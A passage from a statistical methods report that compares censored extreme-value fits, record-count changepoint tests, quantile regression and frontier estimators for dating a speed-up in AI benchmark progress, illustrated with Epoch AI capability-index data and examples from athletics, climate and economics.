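At the maximum of the likelihood, the average date of the records equals the average date of all releases weighted by w_i. A release that sets no record affects only the weighted average. Several such releases late in the data move that average later. The estimated drift then has to fall to make the two averages equal again, since a lower drift gives late releases less weight.

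In the reordered example from the start of this report, the scores are 100, 103, 106, 107, 102 and 102. Least squares gave a slope of 0.23 a month for all six releases and 2.40 for the four records. The censored Gumbel fit gives a slope of about 1.1 a month, with a scale of about 1.35. It uses the fact that the last two releases set no record, but not how far below the record they scored.

The likelihood also adjusts for the release rate, because every release contributes its own term. If a record comes after four times as many attempts, the fit attributes less of the improvement to drift. The fit can therefore separate faster drift from growth in the number of releases, which the frontier series alone cannot do. Smith's version uses only the best performance of each year, so his trend includes any effect of growing numbers of athletes.

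### Five releases without a record

Suppose ten Gumbel releases have come out, and the next five set no record. With no drift, the probability of this is

(10/11) × (11/12) × (12/13) × (13/14) × (14/15) = 10/15 = 0.67

With a drift of 0.2β per release, the probability that all five releases fail to set a record is 0.33, using the record rate that Franke and colleagues give for the Gumbel case. The five failures are therefore two-to-one evidence for no drift over a drift of that size. A regression on the records would give the same line with or without the failures.

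The result depends on counting only real attempts at a record. If each of the five releases came with two smaller versions that had no chance of a record, and the analyst counted them as full attempts, the two probabilities would become 0.40 and 0.14, and the evidence would appear to be almost three to one.

These figures use only the dates. The full likelihood also uses the height of the standing record. In the next table, the Gumbel location is known at the tenth release and then either stays constant or rises by 0.2β with each release.

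| Standing record above the location at release 10 | Chance of five failures, no drift | Chance of five failures, drift 0.2β | Evidence for no drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1β | 16% | 3% | 5.2 to 1 |
| 2β | 51% | 28% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3β | 78% | 62% | 1.3 to 1 |

Five releases that fail to beat a mediocre record strongly suggest that progress has stalled. After an exceptional record, five such failures would be likely even if progress had continued. A regression on records treats the exceptional record like any other point.

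### Adding a break

To test for a break at a candidate date τ, the analyst replaces δt with δt + c·max(0, t − τ), fits the model with and without the extra term, and compares the likelihoods. Releases after τ that set no record directly inform the estimate of the new slope. Suppose the drift has been 0.2β per release for a long time, and then either continues or stops completely.

| Releases in a row without a record | Probability if the drift continues | Probability if the drift has stopped | Evidence for a stop |
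|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 52% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 14% | 36% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.8% | 22% | 12 to 1 |
| 30 | 0.25% | 16% | 63 to 1 |

A speed-up takes longer to detect from dates alone. If the drift doubles to 0.4β, the long-run record rate rises from 18% to 33%. Reaching odds of 12 to 1 would then take about 40 releases at the new rate, on average. The heights of the records add evidence, so the full likelihood needs fewer releases.

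The trend can differ between events. In Smith's own data, the mile record fits a linear trend from 1931 onwards, while the marathon record improved steadily until 1965 but only slightly afterwards.

Mabe and Smith (2025), in *Is Ruth Chepngetich's Marathon World Record Valid?*, later used a hinge in a related likelihood. They fitted the extreme-value distribution, a family that includes the Gumbel, to the ten best women's times at the Chicago Marathon in each year from 1998 to 2023, except 2020, when there was no race. The negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 393.7 for a constant level, 384.1 for a straight line and 376.1 for a hinge in 2016. The hinge has a lower BIC than the straight line even if its date counts as a parameter.

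Mabe and Smith chose 2016 because Nike introduced its Vaporfly running shoes in 2017. The fit was even better with a break several years earlier, so they concluded that the shoes could not explain all of the improvement. The choice of trend had a large effect on the forecast. The straight line gave a probability of about 1% that the 2024 winner would finish in under 2 hours 10 minutes, and the hinge gave about 25%. (Ruth Chepngetich won in 2:09:56, a world record.)

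A censored fit usually has much less data than those 250 times. It is also unclear what n should be in BIC, since a release that sets no record provides less information than a known score. With 17 records among 149 releases, the BIC penalty for two extra parameters is 5.7 if n is the number of records and 10.0 if it is the number of releases. For BIC to favor the hinge, it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 2.8 in the first case and 5.0 in the second.

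Simulation avoids the problem. The analyst draws artificial scores at the real release dates from the model fitted without a break and censors those that set no record. They then refit the models with and without the hinge, and count how often the hinge improves the fit by at least as much as it did in the real data. This accounts for the search over break dates, and unlike a bootstrap resample, the simulated scores can exceed the observed maximum. The ECI table has the required dates and scores, but someone would have to decide which small models count as attempts at the record.

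### Foster and Stuart's test for a trend

The censored likelihood requires assuming a distribution for the scores. Other methods use only which releases set records, so they work for any continuous distribution. Stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change their results, because the same releases still set records. That would help with METR's time horizons, where the measurement scale itself may cause a bend in the trend.

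Foster and Stuart proposed the earliest such tests in 1954. They count upper records, the kind discussed so far, and lower records, which are lower than everything before. The documentation for a statistical package, RecordTest's *Foster-Stuart and Diersen-Trenkler Tests*, defines two of their statistics:

d = upper records − lower records

s = upper records + lower records

A large d suggests that the level is rising, and a large s suggests that the spread is growing. Under the null hypothesis that all observations are independent draws from one distribution, d has mean zero and, after n observations, variance 2(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

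In *A Generalized Version of Foster and Stuart's d-Statistic*, Tanil (2019) applied the test to a century of annual rainfall in Los Angeles. After the first year there were seven upper records and four lower ones, so d is 3. With a standard deviation of 2.9, this gives a p-value of 0.19, which is no real evidence of a rising trend.

The test has little power because it discards so much of the data. In Tanil's simulations with 50 normal observations and a drift of 0.025 standard deviations per step, d detected the trend only 20% of the time. Foster and Stuart's other trend statistic, D, which also counts the records in the reversed series, detected it 23% of the time. The Mann-Kendall test, which compares every pair of observations and counts how often the later one is higher, detected it 78% of the time. Tanil's test, which counts changes to the lists of the k best and k worst values, detected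 it 63% of the time with k = 15.

An analyst can't compute d from a frontier series, because the series has no lower records. D also requires the scores of the non-records. There is little reason to run either test on AI scores, since nobody doubts that they have risen.

### Castillo-Mateo's tests for a change

Castillo-Mateo (2021), in *Distribution-free changepoint detection tests based on the breaking of records*, tests the null hypothesis that the chance of a record at observation t is 1/t throughout against the alternative that it departs from 1/t after some date.

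Let N_t be the number of records up to observation t, E_t its expected value under the null hypothesis and V_t its variance. For a series of length T, the statistic is the largest value, over all t, of

|(N_t − E_t) − (V_t/V_T)(N_T − E_T)| / √V_T

The first bracket is the surplus of records so far. The next term subtracts the part of the final surplus that would have appeared by then if it had built up evenly. The statistic is therefore large when the surplus falls mostly on one side of a date, and that date is the estimated changepoint. In long series the statistic follows the Kolmogorov distribution, and a value above 1.36 is significant at the 5% level.

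Suppose 100 releases include three records among the first 20 and nine among the last 80. With no change, the expected counts are 3.6 and 1.6. At release 20 the expression equals 2.35, which would arise by chance about three times in 100,000.

The same test rejects the null hypothesis even when the trend is straight. With a drift of 0.1β per Gumbel release, the expected number of records in 100 releases is 12.3 instead of 5.2. If records arrive at the rate expected under this drift, the statistic reaches about 1.7 near release 30, although the drift never changes. Castillo-Mateo designed the test for climate series that were stable before they began to warm, so it can date the start of a trend but can't show that an existing trend got steeper. An analyst could replace 1/t with the record rate of a steady Gumbel drift, then find the threshold by simulation. That version would test for a break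 but, unlike the original, would depend on the assumed distribution.

Castillo-Mateo simulated the power with 100 normal observations, where the mean starts to rise partway through:

| Start of the rise | Number of parallel series | Drift detected at least 85% of the time, in standard deviations per step |
|---|---|---|
| Observation 25 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Observation 25 | 12 | 0.02 |
| Observation 50 | 1 | 0.10 |
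| Observation 50 | 12 | 0.03 |

With a single series, the mean has to rise by about four or five standard deviations before the end of the series for the change to be detected. Changes near the end are harder to find because the rise has had less time to build up. The false-alarm rate was slightly below the nominal 5%, at 4.0% for 50 observations and 4.3% for 100.

The record-count tests did badly when the mean jumped once and stayed there, because a few releases set records after the jump and then the higher record is hard to beat. The tests also rarely detect a decline in a single series, since only 1.4 records are expected between observations 26 and 100 even without a decline. They did very well when only the upper tail drifted upwards, outperforming Pettitt's test, a standard rank-based test for a shift in level. This matters for AI because the best models could start improving faster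 while typical ones do not.

Castillo-Mateo applied the tests to daily maximum temperatures in Madrid from 1940 to 2019. For the hottest day of each year, the tests dated the change to 1990, and Pettitt's test dated it to 1977. For the annual mean, most versions gave 1994, and Pettitt's test gave 1980. The record tests date a change late because warming has to build up before it produces extra records, and the estimated date always falls just before a record. When Castillo-Mateo combined 58 uncorrelated series, each for one calendar day, the estimated date moved earlier, to 1977.

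AI benchmarks could serve as parallel series in the same way, but the same models appear on many of them, so records on different benchmarks are not independent. RecordTest accounts for this by shuffling the time order of all the series together, which keeps the links between them, and recalculating the statistic. Its documentation describes this method for tests of trend.

Another way to get more data from one series is to relax the definition of a record. In *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*, Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020) also count observations that miss the record by less than a fixed margin (δ is the margin, not the drift). In the Gumbel model with a drift of 0.1β, about 9.5% of releases set a record in the long run, and 22% either set one or come within β of it. δ-records generally depend on one another even when the observations are independent,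 so Castillo-Mateo's threshold does not apply to them.

Gouet and colleagues also identify a limit on any method that counts records. If the upper tail is so heavy that the scores have no finite mean, the long-run record rate is zero for any drift. A few enormous scores then determine when records are set, so the record dates contain almost no information about the trend.

### When releases build on each other

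Successive models from one laboratory share data, code and sometimes trained parameters. A good model may therefore lead to a good successor, which violates the assumption of independent draws. The extreme case is a random walk, in which each release equals the previous one plus a random step that is as likely to go down as up. Aliakbari, Manshour and Salehi (2017), in *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes*, review the known results for both cases:

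| | Independent draws | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Record rate at the nth release | 1/n | about 1/√(πn) |
| Record rate at the 100th release | 1% | 5.6% |
| Expected records in 100 releases | 5.2 | 11.3 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 1.9 | about 8.5 |
| Chance of another record right after a record, for large n | 1/n | 1/2 |

A random walk with no upward drift sets almost as many records as independent releases with a steady drift of 0.1β. A test based on the 1/n rule would often report a change in either case. A random walk's records also cluster, as records do with heavy-tailed scores.

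Dependence can also make a slowdown look more certain than it is. After setting a record, a random walk stays below it for the next 20 steps about 13% of the time. For independent releases with a drift of 0.2β, 20 failures in a row had a probability of only 1.8%, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the drift having stopped was 12 to 1. If the alternative is the random walk, the ratio is less than 2 to 1. A lineage of models that also tends to improve would have shorter runs without a record, so the right ratio is probably between the two.

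The long-run record rate hardly changes if a laboratory's models are better than the trend for a while and then return to it, but it changes a lot if each model starts from the level of its predecessor. Aliakbari and colleagues simulated noise with long memory but a fixed average level, and found that the record rate still fell as 1/n however long the memory was.

Laboratories can also set aside failed releases and build on the best model so far. If each release adds a random step to that model, the chance of a record is the same each time, and the frontier rises in proportion to the number of attempts. Doubling the release rate would then double the slope permanently, whereas with independent draws it adds only a one-off β ln 2. Fitting a likelihood that assumes independence would make the faster climb look like a break in the drift, even though the average gain per attempt had not changed.

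*Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* (1993) applies likelihood methods to observations that depend on each other and whose mean shifts over time, with Olympic high jump records as the example. Because each unseen score affects the next one, the calculation has to average over all the values the missing scores could have had, which the paper does by simulation. Most AI models that set no record have public scores, so an analyst could use those scores directly instead of censoring them.

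### When laboratories withhold models

A laboratory may withhold a model because it would not set a record, so the dataset loses failures but keeps the records. If the laboratory in the five-release example had published only the 12th and 15th releases, the evidence against a drift of 0.2β per release date would fall from 2:1 to about 1.6:1, and the censored fit would tend to overestimate recent progress.

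If laboratories always withheld the same share of models that would not set a record, the estimated level of the trend would rise but its long-run slope would stay about the same. A change in that share is more serious. Suppose the drift is 0.2β per release, and from some date onwards laboratories withhold half of all models that would not set a record. The share of published releases that set records then rises from 18% to 31%, so a test based on record counts would tend to find a speed-up. A censored likelihood with calendar dates would find an upward jump of about 0.5β, which is 1.6 points if the scale is 3. If laboratories instead became steadily more selective, it would find a steeper slope. Publishing more models that set no record, such as small versions of a flagship model, has the opposite effect.

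Analysts can't count withheld models, but they can test how much those models would matter by adding invented failures after the proposed break, for example one for every published failure, and refitting the statistical model. If a speed-up disappears after a few additions, it depends on an assumption about how many models were withheld, which nobody outside the laboratories can check.

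## Quantile regression with a break

Quantile regression uses every score and fits a line that a chosen share of the releases fall below. At 90%, the line runs near the top of the data. A censored fit, by contrast, does not use the scores of releases that set no record, and small models pull down an ordinary least-squares line through the full series.

The main advantage of quantile regression is that the number of releases doesn't affect the slope if all releases come from the same moving distribution. In the earlier example, where the number of releases quadruples every year, the running maximum climbs 12.2 points a year, but the 90% line climbs only 8, the same as the drift.

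### A loss with a tilt

An analyst can find the 75% quantile of a list of scores by sorting them and counting. Sorting doesn't work for a trend line, because the level changes from one release to the next. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, instead defined the quantile as the solution to a minimization problem, which can also be solved for a line.

Let θ be the chosen share. (Most textbooks write τ, which here stands for the break date.) For a guess m, each score y adds

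θ·(y − m) if y is above m, and (1 − θ)·(m − y) if y is below it.

This is the tilted absolute loss. With θ = 0.75, a score one point above the guess costs three times as much as a score one point below it. For the six releases from the start of this report, with scores of 100, 102, 102, 103, 106 and 107 in order of size, the totals are:

| Guess | Cost of scores above | Cost of scores below | Total |
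|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 7.50 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| 103 | 5.25 | 1.25 | 6.5 |
| 106 | 0.75 | 4.25 | 5.0 |
| 107 | 0 | 5.50 | 5.5 |

The total is smallest at 106, the 75% quantile. Raising the guess from 103 to 106 adds 0.25 per point for each of the four scores at or below 103 and subtracts 0.75 per point for each of the two above, so the total falls. Raising it from 106 to 107 adds 0.25 for each of five scores and subtracts 0.75 for only one, so the total rises. In general, raising the guess lowers the total until the share of scores at or below the guess reaches θ. If θ is one half, errors on both sides have equal weight and the minimum is at the median.

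The quantile does not depend on how far the highest scores lie above the guess. If the 107 had been 150, the mean of the six scores would have been 110.5 instead of 103.3, but the 75% quantile would still have been 106. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, calls quantiles "inherently local" for this reason.

### From one number to two joined lines

For a trend, the analyst replaces the guess with a line a + b·t and chooses a and b to minimize the total tilted loss. The fitted line usually passes exactly through two of the points. By Koenker's rule, if N of the n points lie strictly below the line, θ must be between N/n and (N + 2)/n. The points above the line have the same average date as all the points, apart from a small adjustment for the two on the line. If late releases were over-represented above it, a steeper line would have a lower loss.

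The 90% line for all 149 models in Epoch AI's data passes through Megatron-Turing NLG (January 2022) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and rises 10.9 points a year. Thirteen models lie above it and 134 below. The 95% line rises 10.3 points a year and has six models above it. GPT-4 is above both lines, so raising its score from 125.8 to 140 would not change either of them, but it would change a least-squares line through the 17 records a great deal.

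To model a break at time τ, the analyst adds the hinge term c·max(0, t − τ) and minimizes the same loss. In the next table, the break is on 8 April 2024, the date Epoch AI found.

| Line with a bend on 8 April 2024 | Slope before, points a year | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 17 records | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| 95% quantile, 149 models | 4.6 | 16.4 | 3.5 |
| 90% quantile | 6.1 | 17.2 | 2.8 |
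| Median | 9.2 | 20.9 | 2.3 |

All four lines get steeper. Growth in the number of releases can't be the whole explanation, because that alone would leave the quantiles unchanged.

The fitted lines also extrapolate poorly. At the break, the median line is 11 points below the 95% line, but it climbs 4.5 points a year faster. It would overtake the 95% line in October 2026, although a true median can't be higher than a 95% quantile.

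### How close to the frontier

People who care about the best systems will want a high quantile, but fewer releases then determine the line. Ten percent of 149 is about 15 releases, and five percent is about seven. For independent scores around a constant level, the standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately

√(θ(1 − θ)) / (f·√n)

where f is the density of the scores at that quantile. The numerator shrinks as θ approaches 1, but in the upper tail the density shrinks faster. The table applies the formula to 149 releases with a Gumbel scale of 3 points, and to a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

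| Quantile | Releases above it | Standard error, Gumbel | Standard error, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 90% | 15 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 1 or 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The dates of the 149 models have a standard deviation of about a year, so the error in a straight line's slope, in points a year, is about as large as the error in its level. With a bend, each slope is estimated from only part of the data, so it is less certain. The formula is unreliable at θ = 99%, where the estimate depends on one or two models. As θ approaches 100%, the line becomes an envelope around the data.

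Foresters also have to choose a quantile when they estimate the self-thinning line, the upper limit on how many trees of a given size can grow in a stand. According to *Estimating the self‐thinning boundary line for oak mixed forests in central China*, most studies use the 90%, 95% or 99% quantile. That study tried five values between 90% and 99%, which is sensible when there is no theoretical reason to prefer one.

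Quantiles have two further advantages for METR's time horizons. First, a quantile of the logarithms converts exactly back into hours, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the models, whereas converting the mean of the logarithms doesn't give the mean horizon. Second, an analyst could record models above METR's 16-hour limit as "16 hours or more". As long as the fitted line stays below 16 hours, these models count as above the line, and their exact horizons don't matter. A 90% line would reach that limit much earlier than a median line.

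### Testing for a break and dating it

As with least squares, a better fit alone is not evidence of a break. Qu (2008), in *Testing for structural change in regression quantiles*, proposed two kinds of test. One fits the model separately to different parts of the sample and compares the coefficients. The other fits the model once, without a break, and checks whether the points above the line are spread evenly over time.

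For a 90% line, this second test assigns +0.9 to each release above the line and −0.1 to each release below it, then adds the values in date order. The total over the whole sample is zero. If the line fits equally well throughout, the running sum stays close to zero. The full test also tracks a running sum weighted by the explanatory variables.

With the straight 90% line fitted to Epoch AI's models, the sum rises to +3.6 by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. None of the next 79 releases is above the line, so the sum falls to −4.3 just before o1's release in December 2024. It returns to zero in 2025.

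Dividing 4.3 by √(0.9 × 0.1 × 149) gives 1.18. The 5% critical value is 1.36 for a model with only a constant level. Fitting a slope as well keeps the sum closer to zero, so 1.18 is more unusual here than it would be in that model, but the standard threshold isn't enough to judge how unusual.

Oka and Qu (2010), in *Estimating Structural Changes in Regression Quantiles*, estimate break dates. For every allowed set of dates, they fit a separate quantile regression to each period, then keep the set with the lowest total loss. The fitted pieces don't have to meet, so a break can be a jump as well as a change of slope. The method can also add up the losses from several quantiles to estimate one date for all of them. In their simulations, combining quantiles gave noticeably more precise dates than a single quantile when the errors were normal. When the errors had heavy tails, dates from the median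 were often much more precise than dates from the mean.

The method also gives a confidence interval for each break date. In simulations with 100 periods, the 95% intervals for single quantiles contained the true date 87% to 92% of the time when the break was small and 93% to 97% when it was large. A test at the 5% level detected the small break only about 27% of the time.

Oka and Qu's study of American economic growth from 1947 to 2009 shows that a break at the top of a distribution need not appear in the middle. They predicted each quarter's growth from the two quarters before it, at five quantiles from 20% to 80%. The joint test found one break, in the first quarter of 1984, with a confidence interval from 1977 to 1984. When they tested the quantiles separately, only the 65% and 80% quantiles changed, not the median or the lower ones. They conclude that growth during expansions became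 slower, while recessions stayed just as severe.

Oka and Qu's theory excludes explanatory variables that trend over time, which is a problem for charts of AI progress because their explanatory variable is the date. They say that the estimated break dates would have a different limiting distribution with such a variable, so their confidence intervals don't apply to a line fitted to dates. An analyst would have to judge the bend by simulation, as with the censored fit.

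The other assumption is that every period has the same number of observations, as Qu, Oka and Messer state in their guide to the *QR.break* software. In a study of young drivers' blood alcohol levels, Oka and Qu had between 108 and 314 observations a quarter, so they drew 108 at random from each quarter. Using all the data moved each of their two break dates by only one quarter. Sampling this way isn't possible for the ECI data, which have no releases between May 2022 and February 2023. The guide also recommends that each regime cover at least 10% to 20% of the time span, because shorter regimes can produce spurious breaks.

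*Bent Line Quantile Regression with Application to an Allometric Study* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2011) is the closest match to the hinge. Its two lines must meet, and the bend is estimated separately at each quantile. The paper applies the method to the running speeds and body masses of land mammals, so the bend is at a certain mass, but the same line can be fitted to dates. Separate break dates are useful when progress might speed up among the best models before the typical ones, but each date uses less information than Oka and Qu's joint estimate.

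### When the mix of models changes

Suppose ten flagship models have scores spread evenly from 100 to 110. Their 90% quantile is about 109. If the same companies also release thirty small models that all score below 100, the 90% quantile of all forty models drops to about 106, even though the flagships haven't changed. The top 10% now contains four models instead of one, and all four are flagships.

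In general, if a share s of the releases have no chance of reaching the line, the θ quantile of all releases is the

1 − (1 − θ)/(1 − s)

quantile of the others. In the example, s is 75%, so the 90% line for all models is only the 60% line for the flagships. With a Gumbel scale of 3 points, this change would lower the line by 4.7 points. A running maximum would not move, because small models set no records.

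Quantiles and records are therefore sensitive to different changes in which models are released. Releasing more strong models raises the running maximum but barely changes a quantile, while releasing more weak models lowers the quantile without affecting the running maximum. An analyst who sees a break in only one of them should check whether the number or mix of releases changed at that time.

The mix of models in Epoch AI's data changed a lot. The table shows how many models scored more than 20 points below the best score at the time of their release.

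| Period | Models | More than 20 points behind the record | Where the 90% line falls among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to 2022 | 9 | 2 | 87% quantile |
| 2023 | 35 | 21 | 75% |
| 2024 | 50 | 8 | 88% |
| 2025 | 55 | 0 | 90% |

Weak models made up 60% of releases in 2023 and none in 2025. This pushes the 90% line down in 2023 and back up in 2024, which would look like a slowdown followed by a speed-up. The effect is a little over 2 points each way with a scale of 3 points, and about 4 points with a scale of 5.

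A search over break dates finds a break in just that period. The table gives the total tilted loss of the 90% line for several dates.

| Date of the bend | Loss | Slope before, points a year | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 3 October 2023 | 189 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| 1 January 2024 | 191 | 4.2 | 17.3 |
| 8 April 2024 | 196 | 6.1 | 17.2 |
| 12 September 2024 | 207 | 8.4 | 19.6 |

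The loss is lowest for a break around October or November 2023, half a year before the break in the records. With the break in October, the first segment is flat, which would mean that models near the top made no progress between early 2022 and late 2023. That is hard to believe, since GPT-4 came out in between. But GPT-4 is above the line, so its distance from the line doesn't affect the fit, while the many small models of 2023 keep the line low.

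The changing mix doesn't explain everything, because an effect of 2 to 4 points is small next to a line that rises about 17 points a year after the break. The slope after the break is much the same for the three earlier dates, so the recent pace of progress is much better established than the earlier one. Most of the uncertainty about the size of the speed-up comes from the years before it.

### Different ranks in the same years

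A simpler check without a fitted line compares the same rank from one calendar year to the next. The table does this for the ECI. Its last row includes only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, excluding the small Gemma models.

| Rank within the year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Gain to 2024 | Gain to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 125.8 | 142.3 | 154.0 | 16.5 | 11.7 |
| 90% quantile | 118.2 | 130.8 | 150.0 | 12.5 | 19.2 |
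| Median | 102.2 | 122.4 | 141.7 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| Median, three companies | 119.2 | 128.6 | 142.4 | 9.5 | 13.8 |

According to this table, progress slowed down at the very top, sped up just below it and stayed steady in the middle. The slowdown at the top depends on OpenAI having released o1, the best model of 2024, on 17 December. If o1 had come out three weeks later, the best score of 2024 would have been 136.4, and the gains would be 10.6 and then 17.6 points, which would look like a strong acceleration. The 90% quantiles would not change, and the medians would move by about 0.1 points.

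The two medians show different trends because they cover different mixes of models. The median of all models rose by about 20 points in each year, partly because small models with very low scores disappeared from the data. The three companies released few such models in any year, and their median gained about 45% more in the second year than in the first. That supports an acceleration among serious attempts at the frontier, though the 2023 figure is the median of only five models.

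## Envelope regression and frontiers with a fixed number of draws

As the chosen share approaches 100%, a quantile line rises until no release lies above it. Economists have fitted lines like this since the 1960s to estimate the most a firm could produce from given inputs, rather than what the average firm produces. On a chart of technological progress, the date takes the place of the inputs.

### A line above every point

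Aigner and Chu proposed the simplest method in 1968, and Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, review it. Of all the lines that lie on or above every point, it picks the one with the smallest total gap. For a trend, the analyst minimizes

Σ (a + b·t_i − y_i), subject to a + b·t_i ≥ y_i for every release i

The total and the conditions are all linear in a and b, so a standard linear-programming routine finds the exact answer.

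The total gap is n times the height of the line at the average date, minus a constant. The method therefore chooses the line that is lowest at the average date without passing below any point. The upper hull has the shape of a string stretched tight over the top of the points, and the fitted line lies along the hull edge that spans the average date.

For the six releases from the start of this report, the average date is month 2.5, and the edge above it runs through the records at months 1, 4 and 5. The envelope's slope is 1.00 a month, against 1.26 for least squares on the full series and 1.29 on the frontier series. With so few points, quantile regression at any quantile above two-thirds gives the same line. In general, the quantile line becomes the envelope somewhere between 1 − 2/n and 1 − 1/n, or between 98.7% and 99.3% for 149 models.

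A single scoring error can change the line's slope substantially. If the month-2 release had scored 106 instead of 102, the edge over month 2.5 would run from month 2 to month 5, and the slope would fall to 0.33. The same error in month 3 would raise it to 1.50. The least-squares slope for all six releases would move only to 1.14 and 1.37, respectively. An error in a release that stays below the line does not affect the line.

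The straight envelope of the 149 models in the Epoch Capabilities Index touches GPT-3.5 (March 2022) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and rises 9.6 points a year. Those two models are far apart in time, so an error of a few points in either has little effect on the slope. Adding a break makes the slopes more sensitive to such errors, because each piece spans a shorter period. The table shows hinges with a break on 8 April 2024, fitted to the 17 records. The envelope hinge touches only three of them (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-pro).

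| Fit | Slope before, points a year | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 7.2 | 13.0 | 1.80 |
| Envelope, GPT-3.5 scored 3 points lower | 8.6 | 11.8 | 1.37 |
| Least squares | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Least squares, GPT-3.5 scored 3 points lower | 8.6 | 15.5 | 1.79 |

An error of three points is small for GPT-3.5, whose 90% interval is 18 points wide, but it removes more than half of the speed-up in the envelope. It even changes the slope after the break, two years after GPT-3.5 came out.

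There is also no standard test for the bend. Aigner and colleagues note that the linear program gives the maximum-likelihood line if the gaps follow an exponential distribution. But the usual theory of standard errors doesn't apply, because the range of possible scores depends on the line. BIC is unreliable for the same reason. A rising envelope also touches only records, so the release-rate effect raises it as much as it raises the running maximum.

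In 1971 Timmer made the method less sensitive to outliers by letting a set share of the observations lie above the line, much as a quantile line does. Aigner and colleagues objected that the choice of share was essentially arbitrary, and that a frontier with points above it is no longer a maximum unless those points contain errors.

### Separating luck from shortfall

Their own solution, stochastic frontier analysis, gives each observation two errors:

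score = a + b·t + v − u

They assume the noise v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ_v. The shortfall u is never negative and follows a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a normal curve, with width σ_u. In their farming example, a crop lost to drought is bad luck and counts toward v, while careless work counts toward u. For AI models, v would hold scoring error and u would hold the gap between a small, cheap model and the best that anyone could have built at the time.

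Nobody observes v and u separately, only their sum. But noise spreads scores evenly in both directions, while shortfalls only pull them down, so a long lower tail points to shortfalls. For the half-normal case, the sum has

- mean −0.80·σ_u
- variance σ_v² + 0.36·σ_u²
- third moment around the mean −0.22·σ_u³

The third moment measures lopsidedness and depends only on σ_u. An analyst can fit ordinary least squares, estimate σ_u from the lopsidedness of the residuals and then σ_v from their variance, and raise the fitted line by 0.80·σ_u. Maximum likelihood, which Aigner and colleagues recommend, uses the whole shape of the distribution.

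If the shortfall has the same distribution throughout, the average release lies the same distance below the frontier at every date, so the frontier is parallel to the least-squares line through all the releases. Stochastic frontier analysis estimates that distance, but in this case it gives essentially the same slope and bend as least squares on the full series.

The separation fails if the residuals are not skewed downwards. If developers publish the best of many attempts, the scores may follow a Gumbel distribution, which has its longer tail at the top. The estimated shortfall may then be zero, which would reduce the method to ordinary least squares.

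It also does badly in small samples. Aigner and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 50 observations each, with the true frontier at 1.0. When σ_u was 1.66 times σ_v, the estimated frontier averaged 0.88. When σ_u was 0.83 times σ_v, it averaged 0.55, barely above the average observation at 0.49. Estimates from datasets of 100 observations were no better.

To test for a break, the analyst adds c·max(0, t − τ) to the frontier, maximizes the likelihood at each candidate date τ, and compares the best fit with the fit that has no bend. The shortfall must also be free to change, because if σ_u is held constant, the disappearance of weak models from the Epoch data between 2023 and 2025 looks like a faster-rising frontier. Letting σ_u vary with the date fixes this in principle, but then there must be enough data to estimate how lopsided the scores were in each period. The Epoch data include only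 44 models from before 2024, fewer than in the simulations that went wrong.

### The expected best of m releases

An envelope rises when there are more releases. Cazals, Florens and Simar (2001), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, avoid this by fixing the number of competitors. Their order-m frontier is the expected best result among m firms drawn at random. Suppose a period has n scores, sorted from the lowest, y_1, to the highest, y_n. The estimate is

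Σ y_j · [(j/n)^m − ((j − 1)/n)^m]

The bracket is the chance that y_j is the best of m draws with replacement.

If the six example releases had all come out in one month, the expected best of three draws would be 105.4. The top score of 107 has a weight of 42%, the 106 has 28%, and the other four share the rest. With m = 1 draw, the estimate is the average of the six scores. As m grows, the weight of the top score approaches 100% and the estimate approaches the maximum.

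The choice of m therefore controls how much one extreme score matters. If the score of 107 were 150, the average would rise by 7 points, the expected best of three by 18 and the maximum by 43, while the 75% quantile would not change. *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling* explains why this is a compromise. An exceptional output is what a producer hopes for, so an analyst has no reason to ignore it unless the measurement may be wrong.

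Cazals and colleagues applied the method to the labour costs of about 10,000 French post offices in 1994. Because lower costs are better, they estimated the expected minimum of m draws. With m = 30, 27% of the offices had lower costs than the order-m frontier. With m = 50, about 10% did, and the share stayed fairly stable for larger m, so they suggested checking those offices for errors.

They also proved that, for a fixed m, the errors of the estimate are approximately normal in large samples. Ordinary confidence intervals therefore work, but they don't for a maximum. Daouia, Florens and Simar (2021) developed a more robust variant in *Robustified Expected Maximum Production Frontiers*.

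For Gumbel releases with drift δ and scale β, the expected best of m in period k is

δk + β(ln m + 0.577)

The trend line does not depend on the number of releases, even if that number quadruples every year. Its slope is δ, and m affects only its height. This holds for any distribution that moves up without changing shape. If the spread is widening, larger values of m give steeper slopes, so fitting the trend with two or three values of m is a useful check.

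The analyst divides the data into periods, draws m releases at random from each, and records the best score from each period's draw. After repeating this many times, the analyst averages the best scores for each period and fits the trend line or hinge to those averages. This also removes the start-up effect, because no score carries over from one period to the next.

Drawing with replacement, as Cazals and colleagues do, makes the estimate too low when a period has few releases, because the estimate can never exceed the best score in the period. With 5 Gumbel releases and m = 10, it will on average be at least β ln 2 too low, or 2.1 points if the scale β is 3. Sparse early periods would then make the trend too steep. Drawing without replacement gives the right average as long as every period has at least m releases. In the example, the expected best of three is then 105.9. The Epoch data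 have so few models from 2022 that we could learn little about the years before the break even with this method.

The next table applies the methods to the earlier example, with a drift of 8 points a year and a scale of 3. In the last row, the number of strong models stays constant while weak models, which have no chance of setting a record, disappear.

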